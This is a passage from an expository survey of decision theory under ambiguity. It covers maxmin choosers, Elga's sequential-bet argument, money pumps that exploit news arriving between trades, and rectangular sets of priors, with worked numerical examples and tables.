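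If she has a single prior that gives H probability x, B adds 25x − 10 to the expected value of whatever she holds, so her holdings don't affect whether she should accept B. But linear utility does not determine which prior she should use, and maxmin values each total by its own worst prior. The worst prior for A gives H probability 0.8, where B has an expected value of +10, and adding B raises the worst value from −5 to 5. When she holds nothing, her position is worth 0 under every prior, and adding B lowers its worst value.

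A rule that holdings must never affect a choice would exclude maxmin altogether. A maxmin chooser who owns only the red ticket, whose lower and upper prices are 30 and 70, will sell it for 50. If she owns nothing, she will not sell one short for 50, although both sales change her wealth by the same amounts. She will treat the two kinds of sale alike in every case only if her lower and upper prices are always equal, and so only if she has a single prior. The extended objection therefore assumes what Elga set out to prove. Maxmin is still inconvenient, since a maxmin chooser must keep track of everything she holds and a person with a single prior need not.

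Elga also considers two rules that do not depend on the bets a person already holds. One is the midpoint rule, under which a person whose probability for H ranges from 10% to 80% bets as if it were 45%. She would then value at exactly 45 a ticket that pays 100 if H is true, which he finds as odd as requiring an exact probability when the evidence is too thin to support one. In the errata, he adds that the rule is worse than he had claimed, because Sarah Moss had shown that it can lead to bets that fit no single prior. Suppose someone knows nothing about which of three colours a ball has. Her range for each colour runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, so she buys a contract on each at 0.45. She pays 1.35 in total and is certain to get back only 1.

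Under the narrowing rule, someone who refuses A narrows her range for H to between 60% and 80%, which makes B attractive. But the rule would also make a person who could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket confident of rain once she put on the poncho. Her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather, so Elga rejects the rule.

### Rules that leave the second choice open

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler denies that the main premise follows from the principle that one should never choose an option that does worse in every state than another available option. Taking both bets pays more in every state than taking neither, but the agent never chooses between those two packages. She decides about A first and, once that is settled, about B. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions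 are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices without them.

Chandler also finds that the backward induction requires more than knowing about the offers. The chooser must be certain that she will choose rationally the second time, that her probabilities for H will not change, and that she will remember what she did about A. She must also know her own set of priors. He proves that under these conditions maxmin leads her to accept at least one of the bets, whatever her set of priors.

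Three more permissive rules fail even under these conditions. The first is Levi's rule, or E-admissibility. The second permits any option unless some alternative is better under every prior. The third permits any option unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

Suppose a person has only two priors, one that makes H certain and one that makes it impossible. Whatever she did about A, Levi's rule lets her take or refuse B, because each choice is best under one of the priors. She therefore cannot predict what she will do. If she thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse B, whether or not she holds A, then under the prior that makes H certain, taking A has an expected value of half of 5 plus half of −10, or −2.5. Refusing A has an expected value of half of 15 plus half of 0, or 7.5. So she may refuse A. When B comes, she may refuse that too,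 because refusing is best under the prior that makes H impossible. Chandler's own figures use the prior that makes H impossible for the first step, but under that prior taking A is better, with an expected value of 10 against −5 for refusing. His conclusion holds if the first step uses the other prior.

The same person does better under maxmin because it gives a complete ranking of her options. Except in ties, it determines what she will do about B, so she can plan for it. The more permissive rules leave her free at each step, and this freedom allows her to end up with nothing.

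### People who cannot predict their own bets

Mahtani accepts the backward-induction calculation but doubts that it helps the people imprecise probabilities are meant to describe. For example, a contract might pay 1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant date. Someone with a vague opinion will gladly buy it for 0.01 and will refuse it at 0.99. At 0.45 she may waver and decide on a whim, as she might if asked to guess whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. Five minutes later she might decide the other way on the same evidence.

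According to Mahtani, such instability is typical of people with imprecise probabilities and arises at every price between their lowest and highest probabilities. For someone who has refused A, taking B is equivalent to buying contracts on H at 0.40, well inside the range from 0.1 to 0.8. She cannot tell in advance whether she will buy, so she cannot work backwards from that choice.

Mahtani concludes that a satisfactory rule must allow unstable betting but make it irrational to refuse both bets. Maxmin fails the first requirement if people are supposed to follow it literally. The planning and sequence proposals might meet both, but they face the objection about Sally. Mahtani does not think requiring precise probabilities is an easy way out either, because it would make nearly everybody irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

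Her objection is about how well maxmin describes people. A person who follows the rule does not waver at 0.45, because her lower price is 0.10. If she holds nothing, she refuses, and will refuse again five minutes later. She can predict these refusals, so she collects the 5 dollars. Someone with a vague opinion and no fixed rule lacks this protection, and economists who use maxmin to model such people cannot assume that they would pass Elga's test.

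Mahtani also discusses Moss's argument that refusing both bets can be reasonable if a person changes her mind between them, for example after long and difficult thought. This argument does not apply to Elga's bets, because they follow each other so quickly and can concern something so trivial.

### Sud's rule and the three doors

Sud designed a rule for people who cannot predict their later choices. In his example, Annie has the same range of probabilities for H, and when she decides on B, she may do anything that is best under one of her priors. She first considers whole plans. Taking A alone is best if the probability of H is below 0.4, taking both is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking B alone is best above 0.6. Taking neither is not the best plan under any prior.

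If Annie takes A, she will complete an acceptable plan whatever she later does about B. If she refuses A, she may also refuse B and end up with nothing. Sud's rule forbids choosing an option that might lead to an unacceptable plan when another option is sure to lead to an acceptable one, so Annie has to take A. The rule ignores the past, so she can judge B the same way whether she refused A or was never offered it, as Elga's objection requires.

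In one objection to the rule, Annie decides about A and her twin Anjali decides about B, but Annie receives the payoffs from both bets. The possible sums of money are the same as before, but the rule now lets Annie refuse A because she has no later choice of her own. Sud replies that people find it less irrational to miss a sure gain when two different people make the choices, so it may matter who is choosing. Maxmin with backward induction does not need this defence, because Annie can predict a twin who follows the same rule on her behalf as easily as she can predict herself, so she takes A in both cases.

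Sud proves that his rule always leads to an acceptable plan when a person makes a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same proposition. He uses a game show to show where the rule stops working. Michael opens one of doors 1, 2 and 3 and then one of doors 4, 5 and 6. The money behind each door depends on whether a proposition q is true, and Michael's probability for q can be anything from 0 to 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is the amount in dollars if q is true, and the second is the amount if q is false.

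| First door | Then door 4 (4, −4) | Then door 5 (−4, 4) | Then door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 (5, 10) | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

When Michael reaches the second choice, each of the three doors is best under some prior, so he may open any of them. Whichever door he opened first, he can therefore end up with less than another pair of doors would have paid in both cases. After door 1 he may open door 5 and get 5 or 9, when doors 2 and 6 would have paid 7 or 12. After door 2 he may open door 4 and get 9 or 6, when doors 1 and 6 would have paid 11 or 7. After door 3 he may open door 5 and get 4 or 11, when doors 2 and 6 would have paid 7 or 12.

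Sud thinks this puzzle repairs Elga's argument for anyone who found the original convincing. The repair works against permissive rules. But if Michael follows maxmin, he values each pair of doors by its lower payoff, because his priors include both certainty that q is true and certainty that it is false. He knows that he will open door 6 whichever door he opens first, so he is sure of at least 7 if he starts with door 1, 7 with door 2 and 9 with door 3. He therefore opens doors 3 and 6 and wins 10 or 9, depending on whether q is true. No other pair of doors pays more in both cases.

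## How news between two trades produces a sure loss

Elga offers his two bets in quick succession, and the chooser learns nothing about H in between. If she learns something between trades, she has to update her set of priors, which can lower the value she places on what she already holds. An opponent can exploit that drop to guarantee that she loses money.

### A fair coin and an unknown event

Someone tosses a fair coin, and H is the proposition that it lands heads. U is a proposition the chooser knows very little about, such as that a distant planet has oxygen in its atmosphere. Her set of priors gives U every probability u from 0.2 to 0.8, and U is independent of the coin under every prior in the set.

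An opponent offers to sell a naive chooser a ticket for 49. The ticket pays 100 if H is true and nothing otherwise. H has a probability of 0.5 under every prior, so the ticket is worth exactly 50 to her and she buys it. A referee who knows whether H and U are true then tells her only whether they match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

H and U are both true with probability 0.5u, and both false with probability 0.5(1 − u). These add up to 0.5, so the probability of a match is 0.5 whatever u is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after a match is 0.5u/0.5, which is u. After a mismatch, H is true only if U is false, so the probability of H is 0.5(1 − u)/0.5, which is 1 − u.

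| Probability of U | Probability of H before the news | After "they match" | After "they differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Whichever answer she hears, her probability for H now runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If the coin and U match, the coin landed heads exactly when U is true, so H has the same range as U. If they differ, the coin landed heads exactly when U is false, which also has a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

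The lowest expected value of the ticket is now 20. The opponent offers her 21 for it, and she accepts. She paid 49 and received 21, so she has lost 28 regardless of how the coin landed, whether U is true, or what the referee said.

The opponent needs no private information and does not even have to hear the answer, because he offers 21 either way. The loss also does not result from the way the chooser updates. Every prior assigns probability 0.5 to a match, so Dempster's rule and the geometric rule give the same range as updating each prior by Bayes' rule.

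The less she knows about U, the more she loses. If her range for U runs from a to 1 − a, the opponent can sell her the ticket for almost 50 and buy it back for slightly more than 100a. He makes almost 10 if the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and almost 50 if she knows nothing about U.

### Why the safety proof no longer applies

A maxmin chooser with a fixed set of priors is safe from a sure loss because she never accepts a trade that lowers V, the lowest expected value of her holdings. The chooser with the ticket never accepts such a trade either.

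| Stage | Holdings | V |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 0 |
| After buying | The ticket, less 49 | +1 |
| After the news | The ticket, less 49 | −29 |
| After selling | −28 in cash | −28 |

Her two trades each raise V by 1. Between them, V falls by 30 because she now takes the minimum over a different set of priors. The proof doesn't apply here because it uses the same set of priors to value her first and final holdings.

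This cannot happen to someone with a single prior. Suppose she thinks U has probability 0.2. The ticket is worth 20 to her after a match and 80 after a mismatch. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 50, the ticket's value before the news. If one answer lowers the ticket's value, the other must raise it. For the maxmin chooser, both answers lower it, because she uses the prior with u = 0.2 after a match and the prior with u = 0.8 after a mismatch.

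Gong and Meng proved that updating every prior by Bayes' rule does not expose a bettor to a sure loss if she buys only at or below her lower price and sells only at or above her upper price. After the news, the upper price of the ticket is 80, so this bettor refuses to sell it for 21, although it adds only 20 to the value of her total holdings. A chooser who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms sells, because she compares total holdings. The example therefore does not contradict Gong and Meng's result.

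Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the mismatch by imagining a bookie who picks a distribution from the chooser's set to make her do badly. If he must pick before the news arrives, her best plan is the one with the best worst case as calculated beforehand. If he may pick after hearing the news, her best choice is to update every distribution and apply maxmin again.

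Our chooser pays 49 because she is guarding against a bookie who has already fixed u, but she sells for 21 because she is guarding against one who can set u to 0.2 after a match and to 0.8 after a mismatch. Against the second bookie, the coin would land heads only one time in five, and she should never have paid 49. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the chooser decides which bookie she faces and acts accordingly. They admit that in most practical cases there is no bookie, only a person who does not know the true distribution.

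They also show the same reversal in a problem with no trades. Someone has to predict whether Y will be 0 or 1, and loses 1 if she is wrong. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. She will see the value of another variable X first, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Her best plan beforehand is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which gives an expected loss of 1/3. But she already knows that once she has seen X, her set will contain every probability from 0 to 1 that Y is 1, and her best choice will then be to toss a coin, which gives an expected loss of 1/2.

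### Paying to remove an offer

A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will sell the ticket for 21. If the opponent offers it to her for 49, she declines because buying it would lose her 28.

Someone who correctly predicts her own later choices and starts with only cash never suffers a sure loss this way. If she refuses every trade before the news, she holds nothing when it comes, and afterwards she will refuse any trade that takes V below 0. Under each of her priors, this plan therefore has an expected value of at least 0 after either answer, and so at least 0 beforehand. She can always choose this plan, so she will not choose one that loses money in every state.

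An opponent can still get money out of her if she already owns a ticket. Suppose she knows that the referee will speak tomorrow and that the opponent will then offer her 21 for the ticket. Today it is worth 50 to her, but she predicts that she will sell it. The opponent now says that he will withdraw tomorrow's offer if she pays him 5.

| Course of action | If H is true | If H is false | V today |
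|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and refuse 21 tomorrow | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pay 5 today and keep the ticket | 95 | −5 | 45 |
| Sell the ticket for 21 tomorrow | 21 | 21 | 21 |

She would most like to pay nothing today and say no tomorrow, but she knows that she will not say no. Her remaining options are worth 45 if she pays and 21 if she doesn't, so she pays. She would pay any fee below 29. Refusing an offer costs nothing, so she is worse off by the fee in every state than if she had kept the ticket. She has not suffered a sure loss, because she may still collect 95.

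To her, the fee is worth paying because, given what she will do tomorrow, it saves her from exchanging something worth 50 for something worth 21. The critic objects that the fee protects her only from her own later choice.

She would also pay up to 29 for the referee to keep quiet, because without the news she would turn down 21. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard this aversion to information as one of the most damaging consequences of ambiguity aversion. Economists introduced ambiguity to model people who lack reliable information, so one would expect such people to value information at least as highly as anyone else. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose not to look at some of the available data would fail Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after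 someone has explained it to her.

One could answer that people often pay to limit their own later choices without being thought foolish, as when a smoker who is trying to stop flushes his cigarettes away. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker's craving has a physical cause which he cannot reason away, whereas the chooser's set of priors is a model she built to help her think about uncertainty. If it leads her to pay for ignorance, she can change it. Their reply is persuasive if she was free to choose the set, but less so if the set reflects her evidence, because then she cannot narrow it without claiming to know more about U than she does.

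### Why any ambiguity-sensitive agent changes her mind

The coin example depends on maxmin and on a particular set of priors. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*), Elga and Gustafsson (2026) aim to show that no ambiguity-averse rule avoids the problem for agents who can rank all their options. They say that someone is subject to a money pump if she will give up, for no gain, what she could have kept for free.

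They describe the agent only by her preferences between options, so their argument does not depend on how one represents her uncertainty, whether by a set of priors or in some other way. For some pair of prizes, one better than the other, she satisfies two conditions:

1. She prefers a bet on H to a bet on U.
2. She prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

Each bet pays the better prize if she wins and the worse one if she loses. If the prizes are 100 and 0, the chooser in our example values each bet on the coin at 50 and each bet on U at 20, so she meets both conditions. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single probability distribution fits both conditions.

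Elga and Gustafsson give a medical example in which each of three procedures either cures a patient or kills him. One has a known 50 per cent chance of success. The other two are new, and the patient knows only that exactly one of them would work for him. If he prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones, he satisfies the conditions. An ambiguity-seeking agent has the opposite preferences, and the argument applies to her with H and U swapped.

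The agent's preferences are complete and transitive both before and after she receives news. Her ranking of the prizes does not change, and she knows all this about herself. Elga and Gustafsson also assume that once she has learned that E is true, her preferences depend only on what each option pays in the states where E is true. They call this assumption Learning Elimination. Formally, if X and X′ pay the same wherever E is true, and so do Y and Y′, then after learning E she ranks X against Y as she ranks X′ against Y′.

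Their example is a lottery with 500 numbers. Someone who has learned that the winning number is either 5 or 18 needs to look only at what her tickets pay for those two numbers. This seems right however vague her evidence was. Learning Elimination differs from Savage's sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse people violate. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options pay the same when some event occurs, the size of that common payoff should not affect her preference between them before she learns anything. Learning Elimination applies only after she has learned something. Maxmin with every prior updated by Bayes' rule satisfies it, because an updated prior assigns zero probability to states she has ruled out.

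The proof compares what four bets pay in the four possible states.

| State | Bet on H | Bet on U | Bet against H | Bet against U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match: both true | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Match: both false | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Mismatch: only H true | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mismatch: only U true | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose she learns that H and U match. The bets on H and on U now pay the same in every remaining state, so by Learning Elimination she is indifferent between them. The same holds for the bets against H and against U.

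Now suppose she learns that they do not match. Since her preferences are complete, she either likes the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H or prefers the bet on H.

If she likes the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H, she has lost her original preference for H. She will lose it whichever answer she receives.

Suppose she prefers the bet on H to the bet on U. In the last two rows of the table, the bet on H pays the same as the bet against U, and the bet on U pays the same as the bet against H. By Learning Elimination, she must then prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. Before the news she preferred the bet against H, and after a match she is indifferent between the two, so she has reversed that preference instead.

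Either way, there are two options, X and Y, such that she prefers X to Y today and knows she will like Y at least as much as X whatever she learns. Our chooser is an example of the first case. She values the bet on H at 50 and the bet on U at 20 before the news, and both at 20 after either answer.

Learning Elimination applies only to propositions that the agent does not treat as negligible, so Elga and Gustafsson have to show that she treats neither a match nor a mismatch as negligible. If she treated a mismatch as negligible, she would be indifferent between the bets on H and on U, but she prefers the bet on H. If she treated a match as negligible, she would be indifferent between the bet on H and the bet against U, and between the bet on U and the bet against H. Since she prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, she would then have to prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, but she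 prefers the bet against H.

A person with a single prior never reverses her preference in this way. Before the news, she values each option at the average of its expected values after the two answers. So if Y is at least as good as X after either answer, it is also at least as good before the news.

### From a change of mind to a money pump

The next step requires small penalties. Elga and Gustafsson call an option "soured" if it has become certainly worse in some way that matters to the agent, as when someone subtracts 1 from every payoff. They assume that she always prefers an option to a soured version of it, and that if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after it is soured by a small enough penalty. The second assumption excludes people who care about ambiguity only as a tie-breaker. Elga and Gustafsson do not count them as ambiguity-sensitive, because they behave just like some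 people who ignore ambiguity.

Let X be the bet on H and Y the bet on U. The chooser starts with X minus 1 and has to decide between two options.

- She can pay another 1. She then holds X less 2, and nothing more happens.
- She can decline to pay. She then learns whether H and U match, and may exchange X less 1 for Y.

If she declines to pay, then after either answer she will value X less 1 at 19 and Y at 20, so she will make the exchange. She foresees this, so declining to pay is worth 20 to her today. Paying leaves her with X less 2, which is worth 48 to her today, so she pays. But if she had declined both to pay and to exchange, she would have kept X less 1 instead of X less 2.

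The same steps work for any agent who has a reversal, since each step uses only her preferences and the two assumptions about penalties. Before the news, she prefers X with two small penalties to Y, but after it she prefers Y to X with one penalty. So she accepts the second penalty to avoid the news and the choice that would follow it.

This requires little foresight. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent will choose rationally at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. Ordinary backward induction assumes that she will choose rationally at every later point, even one she could reach only by making a mistake. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that this is dubious, since someone who has just made a mistake may well make another.

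They argue by contradiction. Suppose she declines to pay. By assumption her first choice is rational, so she will reach the later choice without having made a mistake and will choose rationally there too. She therefore knows she will end up with Y. But she prefers paying to Y, so declining was not rational. Once she pays, she has no further choices to make, and the argument never relies on her predicting what she would do after a mistake.

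Gustafsson's earlier book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes a similar point about money pumps in general, arguing that foresight defeats the standard version but other versions work against people who use foresight.

A simpler scheme works against a naive agent. She starts with Y plus a small bonus. She prefers X, even with a penalty, so she trades Y and the bonus for X with the penalty, planning to keep it. After the news she prefers Y, so she trades again and ends up with Y without the bonus. A myopic agent, who treats each trade as if it were her last, makes the same trades. The naive chooser lost 28 on the coin in this way. She traded 49 in cash for a ticket worth 50, then traded the ticket for 21 in cash.

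Her loss was large because the news lowered the value of the ticket from 50 to 20. Elga and Gustafsson prove only that some loss occurs. The loss may be tiny for an agent who is barely sensitive to ambiguity, although an opponent could try to repeat the scheme.

Elga and Gustafsson present their result as an answer to Ellsberg, who had denied that ambiguity-averse behaviour amounts to throwing away utility. By that he meant sometimes picking an option that is worse in every state than another one, and he was right about single choices. But when news arrives between choices, an ambiguity-averse agent ends up, in every state, with less than another series of choices would have given her. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that to show she is irrational, one would also have to show that suitable agents who are not sensitive to ambiguity escape all such pumps, and answer the general objections to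 treating exploitable people as irrational.

### What the earlier arguments assumed

For decades, critics had used sequences of choices to argue against ambiguity aversion. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, starts from the common advice to accommodate Ellsberg's cases by giving up the independence axiom. As Elga and Gustafsson describe it, his result concerns an agent who chooses between lotteries whose probabilities are partly set by an external process, such as a coin toss or a roulette wheel. She ranks the lotteries completely, never prefers one that gives lower chances of good outcomes, and plans by strong backward induction. If she violates independence, then in some decision problems she ends up with a lottery she regarded from the outset as worse than one she could have secured.

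Seidenfeld's argument relies on the principle that if an agent is indifferent between two options at a later choice, replacing one with the other there should not affect whether a plan that leads to that choice is acceptable. The chooser with the ticket violates this principle. After the news, she is indifferent between the ticket and 20 in cash. Today she values the ticket at 50, so she would turn down 30 in cash to hold it until after the news. But if the plan gave her 20 after the news instead of the ticket, she would take the 30.

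Critics of independence could reply that the substitution principle is close to independence, which they reject. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Seidenfeld tried to answer this objection with a separate proof of the principle. Rabinowicz disputes the proof. Seidenfeld was also not defending precise probabilities. An editors' note after his article describes it as a case for giving up the complete ranking of options rather than independence. Elga and Gustafsson don't use Seidenfeld's substitution principle, outside probabilities or strong backward induction.

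In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton kept a version of Savage's axioms for rational preference without the sure-thing principle and added dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires that what someone prefers to do in a situation not change merely because she gets there. They proved that the beliefs of anyone who satisfies all these conditions can be represented by a single probability distribution. An ambiguity-averse person who satisfies the other axioms must therefore be dynamically inconsistent.

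Epstein and Le Breton assume that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. Someone who prefers to bet on H when the prize is 10 must also prefer to bet on H when it is 10,000. Several theories of choice reject this assumption, and the proof does not apply to an ambiguity-averse person who also rejects it. Elga and Gustafsson's argument still applies to her because it needs only one pair of prizes. They also show how an opponent can profit from the inconsistency, which Epstein and Le Breton do not.

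Al-Najjar and Weinstein connect inconsistency with a loss, but only for naive choosers. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Each bet pays 10 if it wins. A bet on "black or yellow" has a lowest expected value of 3.33, and a bet on "red or yellow" has an expected value of 6.67 under every prior. The chooser can take the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee, say 0.10, to learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, she receives 10; otherwise she chooses between a bet on black and a bet on red.

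A naive maxmin chooser pays the 0.10 fee and plans to bet on red, because this gives her the bet on "red or yellow". Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3. The bet on black is worth at least 3.33 and the bet on red may be worth nothing, so she bets on black. She ends up with the bet on "black or yellow" minus the fee, when she could have had the same bet for free.

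A sophisticated chooser anticipates this and takes the free bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded that sophisticated choosers avoid such dominated choices but become averse to information. Elga and Gustafsson's pump uses that aversion to make them pay, so it works against sophisticated choosers too.

Their argument assumes a complete ranking, so it doesn't cover people who follow Levi's rule or other rules that sometimes leave two options unranked. Gustafsson argues elsewhere that incomplete preferences also lead to a money pump. For a maxmin chooser, whose ranking is complete, their argument depends mainly on Learning Elimination and on the assumption that she does at each point what she then prefers, even if she had planned otherwise.

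## How ambiguity theorists block the loss and what each way costs

The naive chooser bought a ticket on a fair coin for 49, heard whether the coin matched the uncertain proposition U, and sold the ticket for 21. Theorists who defend ambiguity aversion have several ways to prevent this loss, but each requires giving up something that people with a single prior keep.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, describes three properties of which a theory can have any two in full, but not all three. The first is allowing every attitude to ambiguity that people have. The second is consequentialism, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination and which requires that preferences after news depend only on what can still happen. The third is dynamic consistency, which requires that people still want to carry out their earlier plans. Siniscalchi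 calls the result a folk theorem and claims no credit for it.

### Planning around the later sale

Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. The chooser knows her preferences will change when the news arrives, so she picks the best plan among those she will actually follow. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the choices of a naive chooser, who doesn't foresee the change, cannot be rational, because they leave her worse off in every state than other choices would have.

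In the coin example, the sophisticated chooser refuses the ticket. She loses nothing, but she passes up the chance to buy for 49 a ticket she values at 50. If she could sign a contract today forbidding the later sale, she would buy the ticket, and she would be willing to pay almost 1 for the contract.

The more serious drawback is that she may pay not to hear free news, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein call aversion to information. Siniscalchi thinks the label is wrong. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 does not necessarily have a taste for risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. Similarly, hearing the news gives the chooser more information, but it also means that she makes her later choice with her later preferences.

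We can separate the two effects by adding a prize to the coin example. Suppose she already owns the ticket, the opponent will offer her 21 for it whether or not the referee speaks, and a friend will pay her x if she correctly says whether H and U match.

| Situation | What she does | V today |
|---|---|---|
| No news | Guesses, and keeps the ticket | 50 + x/2 |
| News | Collects x, and sells the ticket | 21 + x |
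| News, and a contract not to sell | Collects x, and keeps the ticket | 50 + x |

With the contract, the news is worth x/2 to her. Siniscalchi points out that news can never have a negative value to someone who can commit to any plan, because she can plan to ignore it. Without the contract, the news also costs her 29 on the ticket, so she refuses to hear it if x is below 58 and welcomes it if x is above 58.

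This shows that she does not dislike information as such, but a critic can still ask why she should need a contract with herself. Siniscalchi accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test of whether the person regrets her choice after someone explains it to her. He adds that theorists should study only preferences that have already passed the test. If the chooser has thought through the coin example and still wants to sell after the news, critics who find this embarrassing are describing their own tastes. He also rejects their contrast between the chooser and a smoker with a physical craving. He says that both dispositions are brain processes, and that she would already have dropped her model if she disliked the choices it implied.

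He does require, at minimum, that rational preferences be transitive and never lead to a strictly dominated choice. The naive chooser fails this standard. The sophisticated owner who pays 5 to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn also does worse in every state than if she had refused it. Siniscalchi can answer that refusing was never open to her, because she would have accepted. So the dispute is about whether a person must treat her own predictable choice as a fact to plan around. That is easier to accept for a smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes than for the ticket's owner. She endorses the rule that will make her sell, and only that rule prevents her from refusing.

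### Widening the set until the coin is in doubt

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting the set of priors. Their condition is called rectangularity, and it concerns a particular piece of expected news. Take one prior's probabilities for what the news will be. Then, for each possible answer, take the updated probabilities of any prior in the set, using a different prior for each answer if desired. The set is rectangular if every distribution assembled in this way already belongs to it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, write such a distribution as

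Q = P_0(E_1) · P_1(· | E_1) + … + P_0(E_n) · P_n(· | E_n)

Epstein and Schneider proved that a maxmin chooser who updates every prior by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if, for any priors P_0, P_1, …, P_n in it, it also contains the prior Σ_i P_0(E_i) P_i(· | E_i), where E_1, …, E_n are the possible answers.

The set in the coin example is not rectangular. Every prior in it gives a match a probability of 0.5. The prior with u = 0.2 gives heads a probability of 0.2 after a match, and the prior with u = 0.8 gives heads a probability of 0.2 after a mismatch. Combining these gives heads an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, but every prior in her set gives heads 0.5. To make the set rectangular, she has to add this distribution and all the others that can be built by combining priors in this way.

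| Quantity | Original set | Widened set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads before the news | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Probability of heads after either answer | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Probability of U before the news | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Value of the ticket before the news | 50 | 20 |
| Value of the ticket after either answer | 20 | 20 |

She now refuses to pay 49, and the news no longer changes what the ticket is worth to her. Elga and Gustafsson's proof does not apply to her bets on H and U, since she no longer prefers a bet on the coin to a bet on U. But she avoids the loss by treating a coin she knew was fair as though it might be heavily biased. In Grünwald and Halpern's terms, she guards from the start against the bookie who picks the distribution after hearing the news.

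Bastianello and colleagues give an example in which widening reverses a preference between two bets with known odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, so maxmin favours the second. If the chooser will later learn whether the ball is green, the probability of red in the widened set ranges from 1/9 to 1. When each bet pays 10, the bet on red is then worth 1.11 and the bet on "blue or green" is worth nothing. She now prefers the bet with the lower chance of winning, although she has learned nothing new about the urn.

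They accept this result and interpret each prior as an expert's opinion. On this interpretation, a government that will receive news between decisions should also give a veto to experts whose opinions combine those of the original ones. The extra caution prevents a decision that everyone can see will be regretted. This is a reasonable policy for a committee that cannot bind its successors, but a less convincing account of what one person believes about an urn, since the number of red balls doesn't depend on when she hears about the green ones. Bastianello and colleagues also quote Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who instead think that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. Someone who agrees with them has less reason to widen the set of priors.

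The widened set also protects her only against the news she built it for. Suppose the opponent offers her a ticket for 49 that pays 100 if H and U match. She buys it because a match still has probability 0.5 under every prior in the widened set. This time, the referee announces how the coin landed. Whether it landed heads or tails, the probability of a match now ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so she sells the ticket for 21 and loses 28 again.

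She could widen the set a second time, to allow for an announcement of how the coin landed. The probability of a match would then run from 0.2 to 0.8 before any news. But if she heard that H and U matched, her probability for heads would run from 1/17 to 16/17, a wider range than before the news. A third widening would fix this but bring back the problem that the second one fixed. The limits move closer to 0 and 1 with each round, so a chooser who wants to be ready for either announcement ends up with almost every distribution in her set and hardly ever trades.

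Al-Najjar and Weinstein make the same complaint with their own urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The set of priors is rectangular if a person learns the ball's colour, or if she learns only whether it is black, which leaves the proportions of red and yellow as unclear as before. It is not rectangular if she learns only whether the ball is yellow. They argue that a theory of rational choice should tell a person how to use whatever information she has, rather than rule out the information that causes trouble. Epstein and Schneider's proposal suits models in which the economist knows the order of events in advance, as in many models of saving and investment, but a person who does not know what she will learn next cannot build the right set.

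Games raise a further difficulty, because several people with different information may need to share beliefs. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example in which players 2 and 3 have the same set of priors about what player 1 will do. If the set is rectangular for player 2's information, it cannot also be rectangular for player 3's when player 3 treats the other two players' choices as independent. Aryal and Stauber conclude that an analyst who insists on shared beliefs must either study only games where this problem does not arise or return to having players plan around their own later choices.

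### Sticking to the plan

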